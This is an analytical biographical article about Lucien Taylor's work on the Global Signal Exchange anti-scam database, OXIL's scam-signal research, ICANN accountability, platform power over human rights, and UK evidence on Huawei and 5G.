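The Global Signal Exchange (GSE) began after members of the Global Anti-Scam Alliance (GASA), meeting in Lisbon in 2024, recognised that companies that detect scams each see only part of the operation. A search company may know that a shop is fake when the registrar that sold its domain name and the bank that handles its payments do not. GASA's managing director, Jorij Abraham, looked for an organisation to run a shared database and chose the DNSRF, which already had DAP.live. The partners announced the exchange on 9 October 2024, and GASA's *The Global Signal Exchange* gives 1 January 2025 as the official launch date.

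A signal is information that points to a suspected scam, such as a web address, a domain name, an email or an IP address. If Google finds that a merchant on its shopping service is a fraud, it removes the merchant under its own policies, then sends the address of the shop's website to the exchange. Storey and Zebarjadi (2024), in *The new Global Signal Exchange will help fight scams and fraud*, wrote for Google that the company was able to share such addresses for the first time in the pilot. It shared more than 100,000 and received 1 million signals in return.

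Contributors must pass a vetting process before they can share data, and they decide who may see it. A company can share with one chosen partner, share anonymously or add its data to a common pool. These choices matter to a bank or platform that worries about data protection law or about revealing its problems to competitors.

Each verified member gets a dashboard that picks out the signals most relevant to it. The exchange supplies the information, but members have to act on it themselves. Realtime Register, a registrar that joined a trial, sends and receives signals and expects to identify malicious domains faster. If it sold the fake shop's domain name, it can investigate and suspend the name.

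The last step is feedback. Taylor described the system in New Business' *delivering a stepchange fight against online scams* as including a loop that "rewards swift reporting, threat mitigation, and quality control". Lucien Taylor has listed the lack of feedback among three problems with the existing market in threat data, along with too little data and no celebration of success. GASA also planned leaderboards to show where cybercrime was happening. Neither Taylor explains what a recipient has to report back, or what happens to a contributor whose signals turn out to be wrong. A wrong signal from one company could lead several others to block an honest shop.

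GASA set out what each partner contributed at the launch. Google supplied data, money and AI tools for finding patterns, and the platform runs on Google's cloud service. GASA supplied the organisational centre and its contacts in government, business and charities. The DNSRF supplied DAP.live, which then held about 43.5 million scam reports and had 250 accredited users. Taylor called these "equal contributions".

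Later descriptions present OXIL as more firmly in charge of the exchange. Somos' *XConnect and Global Signal Exchange Partner to Tackle Multi-Service Scams* (2026) describes the exchange as a non-profit "owned by" OXIL and mentions Google but not GASA. A company limited by guarantee has no shares, so "owned" is a loose term, but the exchange and OXIL have the same three directors. The announcement, made in September 2026, says XConnect will add data on telephone numbers. A single scam may start with a disguised phone number and continue through a text message and a fake website, so an exchange limited to web addresses misses much of it.

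### Growth, money and results

At a summit in London in March 2025, the organisers reported that the number of signals had risen from 50 million to 135 million in three months (GASA, *Update on the Global Signal Exchange*, 2025). By December the total had passed 700 million (Global Signal Exchange, *Craig Newmark backs Global Signal Exchange*, 2025), and Meta, Amazon and Microsoft had joined Google as members.

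Newmark, the founder of the classified advertising site craigslist, was contributing his own money, though the announcement did not include the amount. The exchange said his support would help it reach smaller registrars, hosting companies, local advertisers and frontline police, who often lack the means to respond to scams. It also said the support would help it achieve "a sustainable footing by 2027", which implies that it still depended on donors.

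The organisation is small, with three employees and net assets of £84,264 in its accounts to June 2025, according to *GLOBAL SIGNAL EXCHANGE*, another commercial copy of the register. OXIL's staff presumably do much of its work. The partners' stated aim is to halve online fraud within ten years.

The number of signals is a poor measure of progress towards that aim. It rises whenever a large company connects its database, even if nobody uses the data, and one criminal group can generate thousands of addresses. A better measure would compare how long scam websites stay online after a signal about them reaches the exchange with how long similar sites last when no member has reported them. Faster removal still might not reduce fraud, since a scammer who loses one domain name can buy another for a few pounds.

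The most direct testimony comes from members of the exchange. Raul Burgos of Meta told the London summit that early signals from Google had supported successful investigations. This suggests the data was useful to at least one large company, but he gave no figures, and Meta is itself a member.

A more independent source is the Aspen Institute's *Scaling Scam Prevention Through Shared Intelligence*, a survey of 12 exchanges operating in the United States, including the GSE. The American policy institute interviewed six of the providers and sent questionnaires to the other six. It found no standard way to measure the exchanges' impact, and it left open for future research whether an exchange that spans several industries leads to fewer scams. The survey relied on the providers' own accounts, and its sponsors included Amazon, a GSE member, which makes its caution on this point more credible.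 There is therefore no proof yet that the GSE or its rivals reduce scams.

Aspen also heard that some companies join an exchange and then neither contribute data nor answer requests, and that legal worries are a main obstacle. Taylor and her colleague Carolina Caeiro have worked on this problem, coordinating and drafting a 13-page data-sharing guide with staff from Google, the National Crime Agency and the fraud prevention body Cifas. *Connecting the Dots to Fight Scams* (Shek, Miller and colleagues, 2026) also drew on experts from banks, PayPal and the advertising industry. The guide carries a warning that nobody should rely on it as legal advice, which limits how far it can reassure a nervous company lawyer.

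### *Rethinking Scam Prevention*

OXIL Research has used the exchange's data to study how scammers choose their targets. Its *Rethinking Scam Prevention*, published in March 2026, covers 28.6 million signals based on domain names that the exchange collected in 2025. An AI system scored how closely each signal related in meaning to particular groups of people, age ranges and types of lure. A name that promises debt relief, for example, would presumably score highly for people in financial trouble. The researchers then compared the weighted scores.

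The general population was the largest single category, with 34% of the total. Many of the names suggested ordinary businesses such as dentists and restaurants, which the researchers call a "scattergun approach". Lures aimed at people's circumstances accounted for 38.7%: 24.8% involved money, 11% emotional distress and crises, and 2.9% the wish for emotional connection. Among the most explicit signals, 48.1% involved gambling, and their language resembled that of signals relevant to teenagers.

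Older adults ranked only 11th among the targeted groups, while 58.4% of signals related to people aged 18 to 60. Signals for groups with legally protected characteristics, such as people with mental health conditions, made up 2.73%, but the researchers found them more precisely tailored. Some also targeted families or carers.

OXIL Research concludes from this that warning people to be careful is not enough. It recommends "safeguarding", an approach from health care, education and social work in which organisations share information and step in when they see early signs of harm. Taylor said in OXIL Research's *Large scale, AI Analysis of Scam Signals calls for Safeguarding approach* (2026) that consumers "are not the weakest link" and that staff in companies, government and the police should learn to spot the cues and intervene.

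The recommendation may be sensible, but the data supports only part of the argument. A domain name can show what a scam pretends to be, but not who received the message, believed it or lost money. A study of lures therefore cannot establish the press release's claim that passing circumstances, and not fixed characteristics such as old age or disability, "determine risk". The low rank of older adults is similarly weak evidence, because scammers also reach people by telephone and on the doorstep. OXIL Research concedes that older people are probably targeted through a mixture of online and offline methods. The figure for working-age adults is less striking than it looks, since the category spans more than four decades and includes most heavy internet users.

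The sample also depends on what members choose to report. If several of them run filters for illegal betting sites, gambling will be prominent in the results even if it causes only a small share of the losses.

Google is a founding partner of the exchange that collected the signals, and its philanthropic arm, Google.org, supported the report. According to Oxford Information Labs' *Rethinking Scam Prevention*, the wider project also uses Google's Gemini models for the analysis. The report's conclusion does not obviously favour Google, since it moves responsibility from victims towards organisations, and Google is one of the largest. But voluntary cooperation is easier for a platform to accept than a law that makes it repay victims, so readers should know about Google's support when comparing the two.

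The project runs to the end of 2027 and is due to produce a second paper, an app called ThreatCheck for checking suspicious messages, and a training course. OXIL has also started asking people directly about scams, which provides some of the information that domain names don't. In *Safeguarding, not victim-blaming*, Alice Taylor (2026), the company's senior scam researcher, wrote that 89% of people had received what they believed was a scam attempt. Of those who reported a scam, 41% felt that nothing changed and 35% felt they had to solve everything themselves. These answers support safeguarding better than the 28.6 million signals do, because they concern what happened to victims. They also complicate the earlier finding about fixed characteristics, because people with linguistic disabilities were among the groups most likely to be targets, at 35%, ahead of the recently bereaved at 21%.

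## Research and editing at Chatham House, CIGI and the Journal of Cyber Policy

Alongside her work at OXIL, Taylor writes and edits policy research, much of it for Chatham House, the foreign affairs institute in London. She is an associate fellow of its International Security Programme, a role for outside experts who write and speak for the institute but usually earn their living elsewhere. Her Chatham House biography does not say when she was appointed, but she already held the title on 3 April 2015, when PRWeb published *New report offers key ICANN accountability recommendations for successful IANA transition* (2015), a press release about a paper she had written for the Global Commission on Internet Governance.

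The Global Commission on Internet Governance is also Taylor's link with the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank. CIGI and Chatham House launched the commission in January 2014, according to APC, an international network of internet rights groups. Carl Bildt, a former Swedish prime minister, chaired the 29-member commission, which published its final report, *One Internet*, in 2016. A research network supplied the commission with more than 50 papers. Taylor was one of the network's 36 advisers in 2015 and wrote two of the papers. CIGI reprinted the first as a chapter of its book *Who Runs the Internet?* Her biographies mention no other position at CIGI.

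### *ICANN: Bridging the Trust Gap*

In March 2014 the US government announced that it planned to give up its power to approve changes to the root zone. The root zone is part of a larger set of records, known as IANA after the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority, which also covers IP addresses and the codes that internet protocols use. The US approval was largely clerical, but in *ICANN: Bridging the Trust Gap* (2015) Taylor argued that it was also the last tie between ICANN and any outside authority, and that without it ICANN would be a private monopoly that answered to nobody.

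She set out the reasoning again later that year in Oxford Information Labs' *ICANN must bridge the trust gap in IANA transition*. ICANN's directors have a legal duty to act in the corporation's interest. In many non-profits, the members determine what that interest is, because they can vote directors out. ICANN had no members, and its bylaws hardly mentioned the public interest, so it was unclear whose interest the directors should serve. The board also reviewed complaints about its own decisions. People in the ICANN community suspected that it rejected all of them, and an official review team confirmed it.

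ICANN published a great deal and held its policy discussions in the open, yet people still distrusted it. Taylor suggested that the openness might be part of the problem. She cited experiments in which people who knew they were being watched became submissive or reacted badly to the suspicion. ICANN's staff felt besieged by volunteers, some of whom had come to feel entitled. At the same time, two review teams, including her own on WHOIS, had struggled to get basic financial information.

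Her financial evidence concerned risk, and she did not allege wrongdoing. ICANN had about $400 million in cash, and its income had grown from $51 million in 2008 to $78 million in 2013. Travel and related costs had risen by 55% in a year and equalled 22% of turnover in 2014. ICANN had also stopped publishing detailed reports of the travel it paid for at each meeting. Some of the travel money brought volunteers to ICANN's meetings, so the people best placed to question the budget included some who benefited from it. This makes the lack of detailed reports more serious.

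Taylor proposed giving ICANN a membership made up of the groups that already took part in it, with one vote for each member. The members would approve changes to the bylaws, receive the accounts, appoint the auditors and, as a last resort, recall directors. She called this "institutionalizing mistrust", a phrase she adapted from the sociologist Piotr Sztompka, who held that people can trust an institution more easily when its rules do not depend on trust. She also wanted the same oversight for names, addresses and protocol codes, so that the three sets of records did not diverge.

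*ICANN, Dysfunction, the Public Interest, and the IANA Transition* (2015), a post on the domain-name blog Domain Mondo, warmly recommended the paper. Technology Policy Institute's *A Fresh Start for ICANN* (2010) had already proposed the paper's central idea, members with the power to remove directors who broke the charter. Shull, Twomey and Yoo saw no need for this in *Legal Mechanisms for Governing the Transition of Key Domain Name Functions* (2014), part of the commission's own series. They proposed moving the main requirements of the American contract into new agreements and strengthening ICANN's existing structure, including independent review of board decisions. Twomey was a former chief executive of ICANN.

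A more serious objection is that ICANN had tried elections before. In 2000 it let ordinary internet users elect five of its directors, then abandoned the elections within a few years. Palfrey (2004), in *The End of the Experiment*, judged this attempt at global internet democracy a failure. Taylor's plan avoids part of the problem, since her voters would be groups with a continuing stake in ICANN rather than anyone with an email address. But somebody would still have to decide which groups qualify and how many votes the industry gets. She knew from Nominet that a membership can be easy to capture. She also admitted that members would not quickly improve the community's "rather sleepy financial oversight".

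The first plan for membership also raised significant concerns that June, partly because each group would have needed legal personality, the status that lets an organisation hold rights and be sued (ICANN, 2015). In July the working group switched to a single member representing all the groups. Taylor complained that the community had designed the handover before dealing with accountability, and said critics found the resulting 199-page plan too complex.

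American oversight of ICANN ended on 1 October 2016. ICANN's new bylaws let its main groups, acting together as an "Empowered Community", remove directors and reject budgets and bylaw changes. The Empowered Community is not a member of ICANN, so it lacks some of the rights that Californian law gives members, such as suing on ICANN's behalf. ICANN therefore adopted much of what Taylor wanted, but not the membership at the centre of her proposals. Many other people had made similar proposals, so there is little reason to credit the outcome to her paper in particular. The Internet Governance Project's *ICANN's Accountability and Transparency* (2022), written by people who took part in the transition, calls it the start of ICANN's most significant governance changes in more than two decades.

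### *The Privatisation of Human Rights*

Taylor's second paper for the commission, *The Privatisation of Human Rights* (2016), was about companies such as Google and Facebook. Governments have the main legal duty to protect privacy and free expression, but Taylor argued that a handful of companies now managed both in practice, and that three "illusions" made this look more acceptable than it was.

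The illusion of consent concerns the standard terms people accept when they open an account. These terms let a company collect data on almost everything users do on its service, and users can only agree or stay away. According to Taylor's Oxford Information Labs summary, *The Privatisation of Human Rights. New paper*, people from Austria to Yemen spent most of their time online on Google, Facebook and YouTube. If that is right, staying away is hardly a choice, and formal consent is little evidence of what users want.

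Taylor used "the illusion of automation" to mean the belief that software decides which posts to remove. Human moderators did much of the work, and the companies kept them out of sight. She attributed this secrecy to the companies' awkward position: they policed content to avoid government regulation, but the more they policed, the more they looked like the bodies responsible for people's rights.

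Secret algorithms choose and rank what appears on a search page or in a news feed. The illusion of neutrality is the idea that these pages simply show what is there. Companies had also run psychological experiments on their users. In the best-known one, Facebook altered the feeds of almost 700,000 people in 2012 to see whether happier or gloomier posts affected what they wrote.

She proposed that companies offer paid versions that do not make money from personal data. She also wanted finer distinctions between kinds of data, so that a passing remark to friends would not be treated like a permanent public statement. She asked governments, companies and users' groups to agree on moderation procedures that comply with the rule of law. The Register and BBC Radio Oxford covered the paper.

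Taylor's complaint about the "privatisation of human rights" was largely that states had let companies take over decisions for which states are answerable. A lawyer might object to the phrase because human rights law mainly binds states, whereas a company that deletes a post is enforcing a contract on its own property. That is right about what the law requires of companies. Even *Side-stepping rights*, a policy brief by the free speech organisation ARTICLE 19, accepts that platforms are in principle free to restrict content this way, but it says they should still respect users' rights to free expression, privacy and due process. The UN's expert on free expression went further in 2018. In the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Report of the Special Rapporteur*, he called the companies "enigmatic regulators" and said they should base their content standards on human rights law. The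 EU has since dealt with part of Taylor's complaint by statute. Its Digital Services Act, fully in force since February 2024, makes platforms give reasons for removing content and let users appeal.

Her paid alternative has been less successful. Meta introduced a subscription without advertising in Europe in 2023, and users who would not pay had to accept tracking. In April 2025 the European Commission fined Meta €200 million because it had not offered a free version that used less personal data. When privacy requires a monthly fee, people who cannot afford it still face the choice that Taylor had criticised.

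### Standards, scripts and contact tracing

Taylor returned to the power of technology companies in a chapter on Britain's contact-tracing app for a Chatham House collection edited by Joyce Hakmeh. In 2020 the British government built an app that would send details of people's contacts to a central database. Apple and Google gave full background use of Bluetooth only to apps that kept those details on the phone, and the government gave up its design that June. According to Oxford Information Labs' summary, Taylor argued that technology companies can deny elected governments an essential technology as well as lobby them. She partly blamed the lack of international standards that protect privacy. The case is less one-sided than this suggests, because the companies were insisting on the more private design.

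Taylor's work on China also dealt with standards. In 2019 Huawei and other Chinese organisations proposed a "New IP" to the International Telecommunication Union, a body of governments, as a future replacement for the protocol that carries data across the internet. Engineers had developed the existing protocols mainly in voluntary groups open to anyone. "Standardising the splinternet", a 2020 article by Taylor, Stacie Hoffmann and Dominique Lazanski, examined such proposals and argued that they would give governments more control over networks and could split the internet into parts that do not work together.

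Huawei presented New IP as an answer to technical needs, such as very fast and reliable connections. A worldwide switch to it was unlikely, given how slowly networks adopted IPv6, the agreed successor to the older system of internet addresses. Taylor co-wrote a study of IPv6 for Ofcom in 2012, according to her CV. IPv6 had existed since the 1990s and had the industry's backing, whereas many governments and engineers opposed New IP. China could still have used the design at home or sold it to friendly governments.

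Since 2012 she has led her longest-running project, the *World Report on Internationalised Domain Names*, a yearly report on domain names in non-Latin scripts. UNESCO's interest is in languages, because a person who reads only Arabic is at a disadvantage if every web address is in Latin letters. Verisign has cooperated on the report since 2013. Findings from the project also appeared in three reports of the Broadband Commission, which the ITU and UNESCO set up to promote internet access.

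For Chatham House she also wrote a 2016 paper on internet access and cybercrime in the Gulf countries, and a report on a December 2020 conference about British and Japanese security interests in cyberspace, outer space and the Arctic.

### The *Journal of Cyber Policy*

Chatham House dates Taylor's editorship of the *Journal of Cyber Policy* from 2015, the year before the first issue. Taylor & Francis publishes the journal three times a year. According to its *About this journal* page, the founders had both scholars and practitioners in mind, because officials and companies facing cyber threats were "often at a loss for informed and rigorous thinking". They asked for work on international problems from a wide range of countries and disciplines. Topics include cyber warfare and crime, internet access, autonomous weapons and quantum computing.

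The *Journal of Cyber Policy* uses peer review, in which other specialists assess an article before publication. A journal editor typically rejects unsuitable submissions, chooses reviewers for the rest and decides when the reviewers disagree. The journal accepts 34% of submissions and takes 104 days on average to reach a first decision. Readers view or download its articles about 123,000 times a year. Authors can pay to make an article free to read, and some universities and funders cover the charge.

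The Journal of Cyber Policy is based at a policy institute, so it has to keep some distance from the people it writes about. Its editorial board includes academics from Egypt, Japan and the United States, as well as a WhatsApp policy director, a Foreign Office analyst and Sir David Omand, a former head of the British intelligence agency GCHQ. The policy practitioners know how policy gets made, but some of them work for organisations that the journal's authors ought to criticise. Taylor has a similar conflict because she runs a consultancy with clients in government and industry. She also published "Standardising the splinternet" in her own journal. When editors do this, the usual safeguard is to have a colleague handle the review.

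Taylor is probably still editor of the *Journal of Cyber Policy*. The journal's website lists her as editor and Hakmeh as co-editor, and Taylor's biography on the 2025 Internet Governance Forum (IGF) schedule also names her as editor. The journal's page is not wholly reliable, since it still describes one board member as chair of the IGF's advisory group, a post she left in 2021. Chatham House's biography, *Joyce Hakmeh*, credits Hakmeh with raising peer review standards "as Editor", but it describes her editorship in the past tense. Hakmeh was deputy director of the International Security Programme until 2025 and is now an associate fellow. Most likely, she shared the editing with Taylor and has since left the role.

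### Evidence to Parliament

On 28 April 2020, Taylor gave evidence to a sub-committee of the House of Commons Defence Committee investigating the security of 5G mobile networks. Three months earlier, the government had decided to let Huawei supply up to 35% of the less sensitive equipment, such as that on masts, but to exclude it from the core, which checks users' identities and directs their traffic. Australia had banned Huawei in 2018, partly because it expected 5G to blur this boundary as operators moved more processing towards the edge of the network.

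Verdict, a technology news site, reported that Taylor accepted that the two parts could blend in theory but said that "in practice they are not going to". She thought keeping Huawei out of the core was "feasible and plausible". Telecoms Tech News (2020) quoted her as saying that Huawei had been in British networks for 15 years, and that delaying 5G until the country had removed all Chinese equipment would carry economic and social risks.

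The government changed course in July and ordered operators to remove Huawei from 5G networks by the end of 2027. New American sanctions had by then restricted the company's supply of chips, and British security officials felt they could no longer vouch for its future equipment. This exposed a weakness in Taylor's case, because a supplier that depends on foreign chips can become risky for reasons unrelated to where its equipment sits, but it did not refute her technical point about the core, which concerned how networks are built. The House of Commons Defence Committee's *The Security of 5G* (2020) supported the removal in October, and suggested that ministers consider moving the deadline to 2025 if pressure from allies or the threat from China increased.

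She returned to the subject on 19 January 2021, when she and Professor William Webb gave evidence by video link to the committee examining the Telecommunications (Security) Bill, according to TheyWorkForYou's *Examination of Witnesses* (2021). The bill gave ministers powers to restrict suppliers such as Huawei. Taylor spoke about the strategic importance of technical standards and the need to protect critical infrastructure as a whole, according to Oxford Information Labs' *Evidence to Parliamentary Bills Committee*. Her Chatham House biography omits this appearance but lists the Defence Committee and the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy. It doesn't give the date or subject of her appearance before the Joint Committee.

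### Teaching, journalism and AI

Taylor has taught short courses on EU internet law and governance since 2013, at the College of Europe in Bruges, the Sant'Anna School of Advanced Studies in Pisa and the University of South Bohemia in the Czech Republic. She later became an affiliate professor at Sant'Anna's Dirpolis Institute and a research associate of the Oxford Internet Institute. She also kept up some legal work as a consultant solicitor and as an editorial adviser to LexisPSL, a reference service for lawyers. Her writing for a general audience includes a former weekly column in World Politics Review and articles for the Guardian, Wired, the New Statesman and other publications.

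Two Oxford commissions have included Taylor on their websites. One, on technology and elections, mentions several of her papers on how social media affects society and democracy. The other, the Oxford Commission on AI and Good Governance, dealt with how governments buy and use AI. Its biography of Taylor does not explain what she did for the commission, and it lists her research interests as 5G and geopolitics, human rights, disinformation, social media and internet governance, but not AI.
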